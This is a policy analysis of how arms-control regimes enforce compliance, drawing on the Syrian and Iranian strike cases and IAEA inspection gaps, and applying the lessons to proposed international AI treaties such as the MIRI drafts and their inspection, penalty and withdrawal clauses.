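Israel's second strike on a reactor had a better result. On 6 September 2007, its aircraft destroyed a building at Al-Kibar in eastern Syria. The United States later released photographs indicating that the building held a nearly finished North Korean-type reactor suited to making plutonium. President George W. Bush had preferred to expose the site and demand that Syria dismantle it under inspection, but Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, thought that would take too long.

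Israel did not admit to the attack until 2018, so it offered no legal justification. Its silence made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Syria insisted that the building had nothing to do with nuclear work, which left it in a weak position to complain, and the Security Council did nothing. The strike was no easier to justify under the UN Charter than the one on Osirak, but this time few governments objected.

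As far as anyone knows, Syria never tried to rebuild. It had relied heavily on North Korean help and had no large nuclear workforce of its own. The civil war that began in 2011 would have made a new reactor almost impossible, and the Islamic State group later overran the area. The strike probably kept Syria from having a reactor for the first few years, but it mattered less once the war began.

Israel's 2007 air strike damaged the investigation into Syria's nuclear programme. Syria cleared the wreckage and put up a new building before letting inspectors visit in June 2008. They found particles of processed uranium, and Syria refused to let them return. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, complained that Israel had bombed the site before inspectors could examine it and that governments had withheld their intelligence until months afterwards. Inspectors might have proved the breach within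 days if they had arrived before the strike. The agency was still piecing together the programme in 2024, when inspectors took samples at a related site and again found processed uranium.

### Iran, June 2025 and after

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. NPR's *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) reports that Israel's declared goal was to stop Iran's nuclear programme and its ability to make a weapon. Both countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, but their purpose was less clear. Fortune (2026) reported that American officials spoke of setting back the nuclear programme and preventing an Iranian missile attack. It also reported that President Trump said he wanted regime change, while his defence secretary denied that this was the aim.

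Both attacks came during diplomacy. The first began two days before American and Iranian negotiators had planned to meet. Grossi attended indirect talks in Geneva on 26 February 2026 to advise on verification, and the second attack began two days later.

The legal case for the attacks is weak. Israel and the United States claimed self-defence in 2025. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and even lawyers who also accept it against an imminent attack rarely extend it to a weapon that does not yet exist. American intelligence agencies had said in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The claim about an Iranian missile attack in 2026 could have met the test for an imminent attack, but only if that attack was in fact imminent. The IAEA's members have also declared that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the Charter and the agency's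 Statute, and Grossi reminded the Board of this on the day the bombing began. The Security Council condemned the 1981 attack, but it could not condemn these because one of the attackers held a veto.

Estimates of the damage changed with new evidence. A leaked American assessment from the days after the June 2025 strikes found that the centrifuges were largely intact and that the underground halls at Fordow had survived, Fortune (2025) reported. The White House called CNN's report of the assessment "flat-out wrong". By September the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, had concluded from IAEA reports that the strikes had disabled nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The later evidence better supports severe damage. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections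 resume* (Murphy, 2026) says that all three enrichment plants known to have been operating were destroyed or badly damaged.

The effect on Iran's ability to build a bomb was smaller. Middle East Eye, citing Reuters, reports American intelligence estimates that Iran would have needed about three to six months to build a weapon before the June 2025 strikes and about nine months to a year afterwards. The strikes added roughly half a year. These times are measured from the moment Iran decides to build a bomb, so they do not shrink as time passes, but they do not measure how likely Iran is to make that decision.

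In May 2026, Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters that more than two months of war had not changed the US intelligence estimate of Iran's nuclear timeline. Most of the attacks were on conventional military targets, though Israel also hit several nuclear facilities. A real setback would require destroying or removing the enriched uranium, according to Israel Hayom's *US intelligence assess Iran's nuclear timeline unchanged despite strikes on key sites* (2026).

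### The uranium and the inspectors in late 2026

Inspectors had a detailed picture of Iran's uranium until the day of the first attack. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts the total enriched stockpile on 13 June 2025 at 9,874.9 kilograms. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60%. The agency has since lost track of the whole stockpile.

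The attack may have led Iran to disperse the material. As the strikes began, Iran told the IAEA it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* It later said it had moved the 60% stockpile after the first Israeli strikes, according to Davenport's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* (2025). The IAEA believes at least some of the highly enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan, and satellite photographs show regular traffic around the entrance. The traffic continued into November 2026, when the agency again asked to check the material, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

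A new enrichment plant at Isfahan is another gap in what inspectors know. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

| Facilities that Iran has declared | Condition after June 2025 | Inspectors' access by November 2026 |
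|---|---|---|
| Seven that held nuclear material, including the plants at Natanz and Fordow | Affected by the attacks | None since the attacks |
| Khondab reactor, under construction | Damaged | None since May 2025 |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Unknown | Never inspected |
| Three units at the Bushehr power station | Undamaged | Inspected in June 2026 and again in the autumn |
| Ten others, including the Tehran research reactor | Undamaged | Visits to many of them in late 2025, none since the February 2026 attacks |

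The second war undid a partial recovery in access, which the IAEA (2025) had reported to its Board three months earlier.

Iran argues that it is unable to carry out its obligations and has not suspended them. *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026) cites two rules of treaty law, which excuse a state when events make performance impossible or fundamentally change the circumstances. Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, also correctly points out that the agency withdrew its inspectors first, for their safety. Any government would find it hard to show foreigners where its most valuable material is while the countries that bombed it threaten to do so again. But neither rule covers the ten undamaged facilities. The United States and its European partners reply that no technical or nuclear safety reason now prevents inspections at the bombed sites (the UK government's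 *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)). This reply addresses inspectors' safety better than it addresses Iran's fear of giving away targets.

A settlement does not look close. The two sides' June 2026 memorandum required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The Arms Control Association treats the memorandum as the end of the war, but Najafi says American attacks resumed three weeks later, and Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026) still described an eight-month war in November. Iran refuses to send the uranium abroad (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal. The next day the IAEA suggested that Iran could restore inspectors' access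 in "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

### Whether force is worth the loss of monitoring

None of the three countries that Israel bombed has built a nuclear weapon. North Korea, which the United States considered bombing in 1994 but did not, tested one twelve years later. Supporters of force can add that inspectors in Iran watched the stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% grow for four years but could not stop it. If a state waits for the Security Council to act, the weapon may be finished first.

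The comparison with North Korea is less helpful than it looks. North Korean artillery could have hit Seoul, so an attack might have started a war that killed far more people than a nuclear test would. Bombing alone also doesn't explain why the other three countries have no bomb. Iraq was getting closer to one again until 1991, Syria fell into civil war, and Iran may still build one.

Iran's case also allows a direct comparison between force and agreement. American officials estimated that the 2015 deal kept Iran about a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not counting the time to build the weapon. After the strikes, the estimated time to produce both the uranium and the weapon was at most a year. The deal achieved at least as much delay, with inspectors in the plants, until the United States left it. Its limits would have loosened over time, which is the best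 argument against relying on it indefinitely. But the delay from air strikes is also temporary. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* identifies the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, as a possible place for Iran to rebuild.

The loss of monitoring matters most when the dangerous item is easy to move. Bombs can wreck a reactor or a centrifuge hall, and satellites can show whether anyone rebuilds it. Iran's 60% uranium would fit in a few dozen containers, each about the size of a diver's air tank, and finding it again may require the inspectors whom the strikes drove out. The attackers could bomb the tunnels at Isfahan repeatedly and still not know whether the uranium was inside. A trained AI model is even easier to move and could be in another country before a strike begins.

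Force therefore did the most good relative to the harm in Syria, where the target was a single secret building that depended on foreign help and there were no inspections to lose. It did the least in Iran, where the agency had measured the material almost to the kilogram. Threatening force has a better record than using it. Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002 as American troops gathered, and Syria gave up most of its chemical arsenal in 2013 to avoid air strikes, whereas the bombing of Iraq in 1998 ended inspections there for almost four years. Israel and the United States attacked Iran twice during negotiations, so its leaders now have less reason to believe that compliance would keep them safe and will be harder to persuade to accept inspections in return for safety.

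## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Bargaining, inspections and air strikes have each ended at least one weapons project and failed to end another. The table shows the time from the first serious suspicion to the first penalty or concession, except where it gives a different starting point.

| Mechanism and case | Who could trigger it | Who could block it | Time from suspicion to consequence | Result |
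|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA referral, North Korea, 1993 | A majority of the IAEA Board | Any permanent member, by vetoing sanctions | Under a year to a mild resolution, about 14 years to UN sanctions | A freeze from 1994 to 2002, then nuclear weapons |
| IAEA referral, Iran, 2006 | A majority of the Board | Any permanent member | Just over 4 years to sanctions | Enrichment grew until the 2013 interim deal |
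| IAEA referral, Iran, 2026 | A majority of the Board | Any permanent member | More than 7 years to the referral, with no new penalty | Key sites still closed |
| UNSCOM, Iraq, 1991 | The inspectors | Iraq, by refusing entry and risking attack | Sanctions already in place; inspections within about six weeks of the ceasefire terms | Weapons destroyed, but Iraq could not prove it |
| CWC challenge inspection | Any party | 31 of 41 Executive Council members | About 5 days from notice to entry, on paper | Never used |
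| Removal deal, Syria, 2013 | The United States and Russia together | Any permanent member | 37 days from the Ghouta attack | About 1,300 tonnes removed, some weapons hidden |
| OPCW suspension, Syria, 2021 | Two-thirds of votes cast | More than a third of votes cast | About 4 years from the attacks at issue | No compliance until Assad fell |
| Snapback, Iran, 2025 | Any state in the JCPOA | Nine Council members, if no permanent member vetoed | 30 days from notice, about 6 years from the first breaches | Sanctions back but disputed, with no monitors |
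| Bargaining, Krasnoyarsk radar | The United States | The Soviet Union | About 6 years | Radar demolished |
| Withdrawal, 9M729 missile | The United States | Nobody | About 5 years from the public accusation | Russia kept the missile |
| Air strike, Osirak, 1981 | Israel | Nobody | About 5 years from the French sale | Reactor destroyed, larger secret programme followed |
| Air strike, Al-Kibar, 2007 | Israel | Nobody | Under a year | Reactor never rebuilt |
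| Air strikes, Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States | Nobody | Almost 23 years from the exposure of Natanz | Plants wrecked, uranium unaccounted for |

Iran, Iraq and Syria account for nine of the thirteen rows, and what happened in one row often shaped the next. That leaves too little independent evidence for statistics, but enough to find cases that contradict an explanation.

### Six possible explanations

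Agreement among the Security Council's permanent members was not always enough to stop a programme, or always needed, although many experts blame failures on disagreement among them. *Deterring Safeguards Violations* (Acton, 2009) calls enforcement, and specifically building a consensus in the Council, the main weakness of the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The permanent members agreed on Iraq in 1991 and on Syria in 2013, but they also agreed on North Korea after its 2006 test and kept tightening sanctions through five more tests. The United States got the Krasnoyarsk radar demolished and North Korea's reactor frozen without any UN sanctions.

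The target's weakness does not fully explain where enforcement worked. It fits Iraq, which had just lost a war in 1991, and Syria, which was fighting one in 2013. But North Korea built a bomb even after it lost Soviet aid and went through a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Iraq was also still weak in 1998, when it stopped cooperating with UNSCOM, and the Soviet Union gave up its radar while it was a superpower. A better explanation is whether the target can hurt the states enforcing the rule, as North Korea could with its artillery near Seoul, but that makes the Soviet concession even harder to explain.

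Leverage that already exists works better. Iraq was already under embargo in 1991, the Soviet Union wanted the START treaty, and Syria expected air strikes. Yet eight years of sanctions didn't keep Iraq cooperating in 1998, and heavy American sanctions didn't stop Iran from enriching uranium to 60%. Both governments had reason to doubt that compliance would bring relief, given American statements about the sanctions on Iraq and the American withdrawal from the JCPOA. Miller (2019) urges governments to make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, for example by supporting trade with export credits, and sometimes to lift sanctions unrelated to the nuclear dispute.

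One explanation is that leverage works when the target believes it can escape the penalty by complying. This fits more of the cases in the table than any other explanation here, but it is suspiciously hard to disprove, because someone can blame any failure on too small an offer or too vague a threat. Al-Kibar is a clear exception, since Israel offered Syria nothing and Syria never rebuilt the reactor.

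A powerful patron can shield a violator, as Russia shielded Syria in 2017. Russia and China have since done the same for Iran. Associated Press (2026) reported an American complaint that the UN had also faced delays or refusals in appointing sanctions experts for Yemen and the Central African Republic. But a patron's help depends on its interests at the time. Russia pressed Syria to disarm in 2013, and China voted for every round of UN sanctions on North Korea up to 2017. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) notes that challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a great-power patron, but no state has requested one against a country without a patron either, so patrons can't be the main reason they go unused.

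The two procedures that run by default have a mixed record. Snapback took effect in 2025 despite the objections of two permanent members, but it produced nothing when the United States tried it in 2020. Challenge inspections, the other procedure, have never been used. The 2013 deal with Syria had no automatic trigger and still took only 37 days. An automatic rule removes the need to win a vote for the penalty, but some government must still start the process and others must carry out the result.

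Accusers are often reluctant to reveal intelligence, which weakened the American case against the 9M729. But disclosure does not guarantee success. Satellite photographs persuaded the IAEA Board in 1993, but North Korea still refused access. Newspapers have published evidence about Sudan without prompting a request for an inspection. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented American intelligence on Iraq to the Security Council in unusual detail. The presentation did not persuade most members, and much of the intelligence turned out to be wrong.

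### The size of the breach and the identity of the violator

Treaty bodies usually handle small breaches through consultation, even when the treaty prescribes a tougher response. In 2004 the IAEA Board avoided calling South Korea's secret experiments non-compliance, although in 1991 it had followed the Statute closely over Iraq's much larger programme. The quantity of material cannot fully explain the Board's decisions, because it reported Romania over about 100 milligrams of plutonium but did not report South Korea, which had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium.

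South Korea was an American ally, which may have helped it more than the small quantities did. Kaplow (2015) argues that governments deciding whether to punish a violator look at which related treaties and organisations it has joined, because membership indicates what the state wants and whether enforcement is likely to succeed. South Korea had just accepted the Additional Protocol, which may be another reason for the leniency. It also disclosed the experiments itself. All these explanations predict lenient treatment, so we can't tell from this case which is right.

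Permanent members of the Security Council have escaped punishment even for enormous breaches. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans germ weapons but has no inspectorate, and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. The United States and Britain responded by arranging mutual visits with Russia, but the arrangement broke down within a few years.

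The United States has benefited from similar tolerance. In April 2012 it and Russia missed the CWC's final deadline for destroying their chemical weapons. The other parties had agreed months earlier to let them continue with extra reporting. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. This response was sensible because both countries were openly destroying their stocks and a penalty would not have sped up the work. But it left treaty bodies with hardly any experience of penalising a permanent member of the Security Council. The demolition of the Krasnoyarsk radar is evidence that another major power can bargain with a permanent member.

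Roberts (2001) argued that the major powers' ability to enforce treaties was becoming a condition of their special status in the UN. They have failed to agree on enforcement in most of the recent cases but have kept that status, including the veto.

### What the Uppsala data add

A larger set of treaties can show how common strong enforcement rights are. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database built at Uppsala University in Sweden that covers arms-control agreements since 1817. About 60 researchers, professionals and students spent two days analysing it in April 2026, so their findings are best read as preliminary.

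*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) sorts 128 agreements into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, verification, someone with a right of access checks what states do. At the second, states report on themselves, and at the third, they can only consult one another about their concerns. The fourth and largest group, about 50 agreements or nearly 40% of the total, has no oversight at all. Seventeen agreements with verification date from the 1990s, none from the 2000s and only two from the 2010s, so most of the rights that inspectors hold today come from an unusually cooperative period.

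*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, looks more closely at 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. These mechanisms are provisions in the treaty texts, whether or not anyone has used them.

| Who inspects | 61 bilateral mechanisms | 38 multilateral mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| The states themselves | 95% | 53% |
| A treaty body or another outside organisation | 5% | 47% |

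States do most of the checking themselves, although Wan, Tefera and colleagues describe verified compliance as the work of an independent body. States run 78 of the mechanisms in the data, and international bodies run 21. But international bodies hold nine of the 13 challenge rights, and states hold only four. Drafters evidently prefer a neutral inspector when a visit amounts to an accusation, perhaps because the accused state can more easily dismiss a rival's findings as political.

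*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores the same 31 agreements from 0 to 100 by combining six features, including the number of mechanisms, how deep the inspectors' access goes and whether inspections happen automatically. START scores highest at 59, followed by its successor New START at 57, the INF Treaty at 54 and the JCPOA at 49. The BWC scores 19. Treaties on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average, but individual treaties vary widely, and the team thinks the politics of each negotiation explain this variation better than the weapons do.

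High scores did not protect treaties from collapse. The INF Treaty and the JCPOA are near the top of the list, and the United States left both. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which bans military activity on the continent, scores only 17, although it lets observers enter any station at any time. Counting mechanisms seems to underrate a treaty that needs only one broad right.

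*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) counted states that sign an agreement but never ratify it, to test whether demanding inspections keeps states out of a treaty, as negotiators sometimes worry. The number of missing ratifications had no statistically significant link with the number of verification mechanisms or with the presence of procedures for compliance and disputes. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly fewer missing ratifications. The paper concludes that domestic politics probably matters more, but its data can't test this directly.

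The result is only partly reassuring, because the database contains only agreements that negotiators managed to conclude. A proposal that fails over inspections never reaches the point where states could sign it and then fail to ratify it. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the BWC, and the talks collapsed. The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed even earlier.

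### The programmes that never began

The enforcement cases have a similar problem. A government that expects to be caught and punished may never start a forbidden programme, leaving no case to study. The violators in the table are the ones the threat failed to deter, so judging enforcement by them alone underestimates what it prevents.

Suppose 20 governments each consider building a secret weapon. The threat of sanctions deters 15 of them, mostly those that depend on foreign trade. Five go ahead, and sanctions later stop one. Observers would see sanctions succeed in one case out of five, although sanctions or the threat of them had prevented or ended 16 of the 20 programmes.

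In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) argues that the United States made its threats of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws requiring them against states that pursued certain nuclear technology. He studied countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, using a new dataset of American sanctions. He found that sanctions had not halted programmes already under way, but that states dependent on the United States for trade or protection became less likely to start one. The governments that still tried were mostly isolated, so they had less to lose from sanctions.

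Miller also studied South Korea and Taiwan, which both explored nuclear weapons in the 1970s while relying on American protection. The United States threatened to withdraw nuclear and military cooperation, and both backed down. These cases are easier to interpret than those of countries that never showed interest, because both governments had taken steps towards a weapon. They also show that a threat can stop a programme in its early stages, at least when the target depends heavily on the country making the threat.

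The statistical evidence is less certain. In the same decades, among other changes, more states joined the NPT and controls on nuclear exports tightened, and many states that never sought a bomb probably never wanted one. Miller's finding that dependence on the United States mattered makes a coincidence less likely, though American allies also had a security guarantee that reduced their need for a bomb. Wallensteen and Bekaj (2025), in *Preventing Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, conclude that sanctions alone rarely achieve their aims. Their conclusion and Miller's can both be right if sanctions are better at deterring states from starting weapons programs than at making them give up existing ones.

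Civilian nuclear power may strengthen the deterrent against seeking nuclear weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek the bomb, even though they have more of the necessary skills. Their plants attract monitoring, and sanctions could do these countries more damage.

High rates of compliance are weaker evidence of deterrence than they appear, because many treaties require states to give up little that they wanted. The 1971 Seabed Treaty bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, where neither superpower had serious plans to put them. States have apparently complied with it, even though it scores only 14 for verification in the Uppsala data. Their compliance is weak evidence of how much enforcement a treaty would need if breaking it offered a large military advantage.

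Successful cheating is missing from the record too. Inspectors found some of Syria's hidden bombs only after the government fell, and much of what outsiders know about the Soviet germ-weapons programme came from defectors. Governments that discover a breach may also keep quiet, because publicity can alarm the violator's rivals and make cheating look common. Nobody can reliably count these hidden violations or weigh them against the gains from deterrence that Miller describes.

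## What proposed AI treaties take from these regimes

Researchers who draft AI treaties borrow mainly from the OPCW and the IAEA. The most detailed drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites a precedent for nearly every article. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would put the United States and China in charge. Both drafts are illustrative, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will to adopt such an agreement does not yet exist.

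### What the MIRI drafts would limit

Both drafts would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, and inspectors could refuse or pause them. The ban is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2024. MIRI cites the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below current practice.

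The draft treaties would require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the training limit of 10^24 FLOP. An owner who stayed under the hardware limit would therefore struggle to exceed the training limit without linking many small clusters, which the drafts also forbid.

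Article II of both drafts treats unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Inspectors would therefore avoid the problem that chlorine poses in Sudan, where possessing it does not prove an intent to use it as a weapon. The rule is also harsh, because a company that slightly exceeded the limit could expose its country to the treaty's strongest penalties.

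### Challenge inspections that need a vote

The If Anyone Builds It draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference, an executive council and a secretariat, all named after their OPCW equivalents. The council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for members elected for two years. MIRI compares the council to the IAEA Board, but its membership looks more like that of the Security Council, without the veto.

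Any party could request a challenge inspection, and the agency's analysts could also prompt one. If a majority of the council approved, the suspect state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The CWC allows about five days before entry and does not let inspectors search people.

MIRI's clause gives inspectors faster access than the CWC but makes an inspection harder to start. Under the CWC, an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it, whereas the MIRI draft requires eight of 15 members to vote for one. The draft also doesn't bar the accused state from voting. In this respect the clause is closer to the IAEA's special inspections than to the CWC procedure MIRI names as its model. Adopting the CWC's voting rule would be an easy improvement.

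The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, though a majority of the council could change the number. Such limits can be hard to negotiate. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Twenty is generous by comparison, especially as declared data centres would already be under regular monitoring.

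Both the accused state and the state that requested the inspection would have to approve the inspectors. An uncooperative government could reject one name after another, so the agency would keep lists of approved inspectors. Under the CWC, by contrast, the Director-General picks the team.

MIRI's proposed treaty adds protection for whistleblowers, which MIRI says the NPT lacks. Parties would have to offer asylum to people who report violations, and retaliating against them would break the treaty. Defectors revealed a great deal about the Soviet germ-weapons programme, so this protection could matter more than another inspection right.

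### Surrendered chips and military strikes

Article XI of both drafts covers disputes. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the CWC allows. If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, order the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the drafts call Protective Actions.

MIRI traces its proposed council's powers, including the power to order a state to surrender equipment, to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). But the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the CWC, cannot give such an order. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can ask for the return of materials and equipment, and the UN Security Council made Iraq give up its weapons plants after a war. MIRI's council would have no army or existing embargo to back its order.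 It could only "call for" sanctions, which governments could ignore.

Article XII lets a party act on its own if it has credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence or is about to start. The party may take "necessary and proportionate" measures to stop them, including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, it must first try milder steps such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

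MIRI argues that treaties usually leave threats of attack unstated, and that writing them down strengthens deterrence and makes abuse easier to limit. The rules address a weakness of past strikes, such as the 2026 attack on Iran, for which American officials gave several different reasons. But the attacking state would still be the one judging the evidence, and the council's review would come too late to prevent a mistaken attack.

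Such attacks would also be hard to make legal through the article, because a UN member's obligations under the Charter override those under its other treaties. Supporters could argue that a state consents to Protective Actions by joining, but the article also covers states that never joined.

MIRI's precedents for Protective Actions include the UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet computer attack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 strikes on Iran. These cases show that states sometimes take such actions, but they are weak evidence that the actions work, since both bombing campaigns led to inspectors losing access.

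The Iranian precedent could also undermine the rest of the treaty by discouraging governments from declaring all their chips. MIRI observes that the JCPOA confined Iran's centrifuges to Natanz and Fordow, which were both later bombed, and says that concentrating chips at known sites is useful partly because it makes them easier to destroy. A government could reasonably see its declaration of data centres as a target list.

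### Leaving the treaty

Withdrawal takes 12 months under Article XV of MIRI's proposed treaty, compared with 90 days under the CWC. During that year the departing state must remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or disable them permanently, under supervision. MIRI says it could not readily find a precedent for this requirement. The clause was written in response to North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT with its nuclear plants intact.

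Under the text, a former party remains open to Protective Actions if it works towards superintelligence, but no provision keeps a state bound if it refuses to give up its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that kept its chips might be able to build superintelligence quickly, whereas one that had to rebuild the whole supply chain might need a decade or more. The removal clause is therefore most useful against a state that cooperates, which is probably not the kind of state the other parties worry about.

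### A council of two

In Scher and colleagues' version, the executive council starts with only the United States and China and decides by consensus. They argue that the two countries lead in AI and that a small council can adapt faster. This arrangement also lets each country veto challenge inspections of its own sites.

| Provision | If Anyone Builds It draft | US–China version | Earlier practice |
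|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a challenge inspection | Majority of 15 members | Both countries must agree | CWC: 31 of 41 must vote to stop it |
| Time before entry | 24 hours | 24 hours | CWC: about 5 days |
| Ordering a state to give up hardware | Majority vote | Both countries must agree | Iraq in 1991, by Security Council resolution |
| Using force | Any party decides; majority review afterwards | Any party decides; review by consensus | States have acted alone |
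| Withdrawal | 12 months, with chips removed or disabled | Same | NPT: 3 months; CWC: 90 days |

To compensate, the US–China version gives each country its own verification programme. The treaty's technical body must pass everything it receives to both governments unfiltered. MIRI's *Summary* adds that American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve reported training runs on site. The veto would therefore matter less at declared data centres than at secret ones, which inspectors could enter only through a challenge inspection.

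This arrangement resembles the US–Soviet missile treaties and suits two powers that would never accept a majority vote against them. It also shares the INF Treaty's weakness, which is that no third party could settle a dispute between the two sides.

### Why MIRI prefers a coalition to non-proliferation

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares its proposed agreement to a wartime alliance between rivals. Non-proliferation keeps a dangerous technology from spreading beyond the states that already have it, whereas MIRI wants nobody to build superintelligence, including the superpowers that would run the agreement. MIRI also argues that deterrence won't be enough, because some powerful people will believe they can win the race whatever the risk, and that the coalition therefore has to make winning physically impossible.

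The main examples are the alliances between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, and between the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to fight Japan. Both alliances were meant to be temporary, and MIRI likewise wants a halt that lasts until researchers have worked out how to build superintelligence safely. MIRI still borrows export controls and chip monitoring from non-proliferation, and its later *Summary* again compares the agreement with nuclear non-proliferation treaties.

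The coalition comparison explains why rivals might sign a treaty better than it explains why they would comply. Wartime allies could see whether their partners were fighting, but a secret training run would be hard to detect. The alliance between China's Nationalists and Communists was also fragile. Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army in January 1941, while Japan still occupied much of the country. MIRI also concedes that a critic could object that the threat from superintelligence is neither clear nor external. A government that came to doubt the danger would have much less reason to stay in the coalition.

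### Inspections without an accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues draw a different lesson from the CWC's challenge inspections, which no state has used. They want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. A global network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, as well as readings volunteered by companies. Inspectors would visit when the data looked unusual, when a state asked, or when a large facility was due for a routine check.

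This design addresses the political obstacle, but it depends on a low rate of false alarms. If the network monitored 2,000 data centres and wrongly flagged 1% of them each month, inspectors would make 240 unnecessary visits a year. That would be expensive, although frequent visits would make each one less of an insult. A state could still refuse entry, and other governments would then have to decide how to respond.

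Staffing would be difficult too. The Uppsala team says IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The team recommends creating a new organisation rather than giving the IAEA extra duties.

The team also recommends protecting national monitoring by satellite and other remote means. It calls this idea novel for a multilateral treaty because all ten clauses in its data against interfering with such monitoring come from bilateral treaties. However, both MIRI drafts include such a clause, and MIRI correctly cites a similar one in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is multilateral but has never entered into force.

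### Graduated penalties and audits

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes building part of the response into the chips. Each chip would regularly send a licensing authority proof of compliance. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some capabilities but would not shut down at once. An expired licence could slow the chip or shut it off completely. Chips in military or other isolated systems could work offline and renew their licences periodically.

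The MIRI drafts also set out responses that escalate in steps, from extra monitoring to sanctions, then an appeal to the Security Council, and finally the use of force. Cutting off computing access is more practical than most of these, because it targets the means of committing the breach and harms few bystanders if limited to the offending site. But Gomes's initial rules would record large training runs without capping them, and older chips without the necessary hardware would stay in use for years.

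*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Audits suit an industry dominated by private companies, but they would not by themselves settle what happens after a bad result, when a government might have to punish a company it regards as a national asset.

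### The missing snapback

Neither MIRI draft includes a true snapback, and the Uppsala design automates inspections but not penalties. Gomes's check-in comes closest to a snapback because the restriction takes effect without a vote. However, its trigger is a missed report rather than another party's complaint, so a state that could fake its reports would face no penalty.

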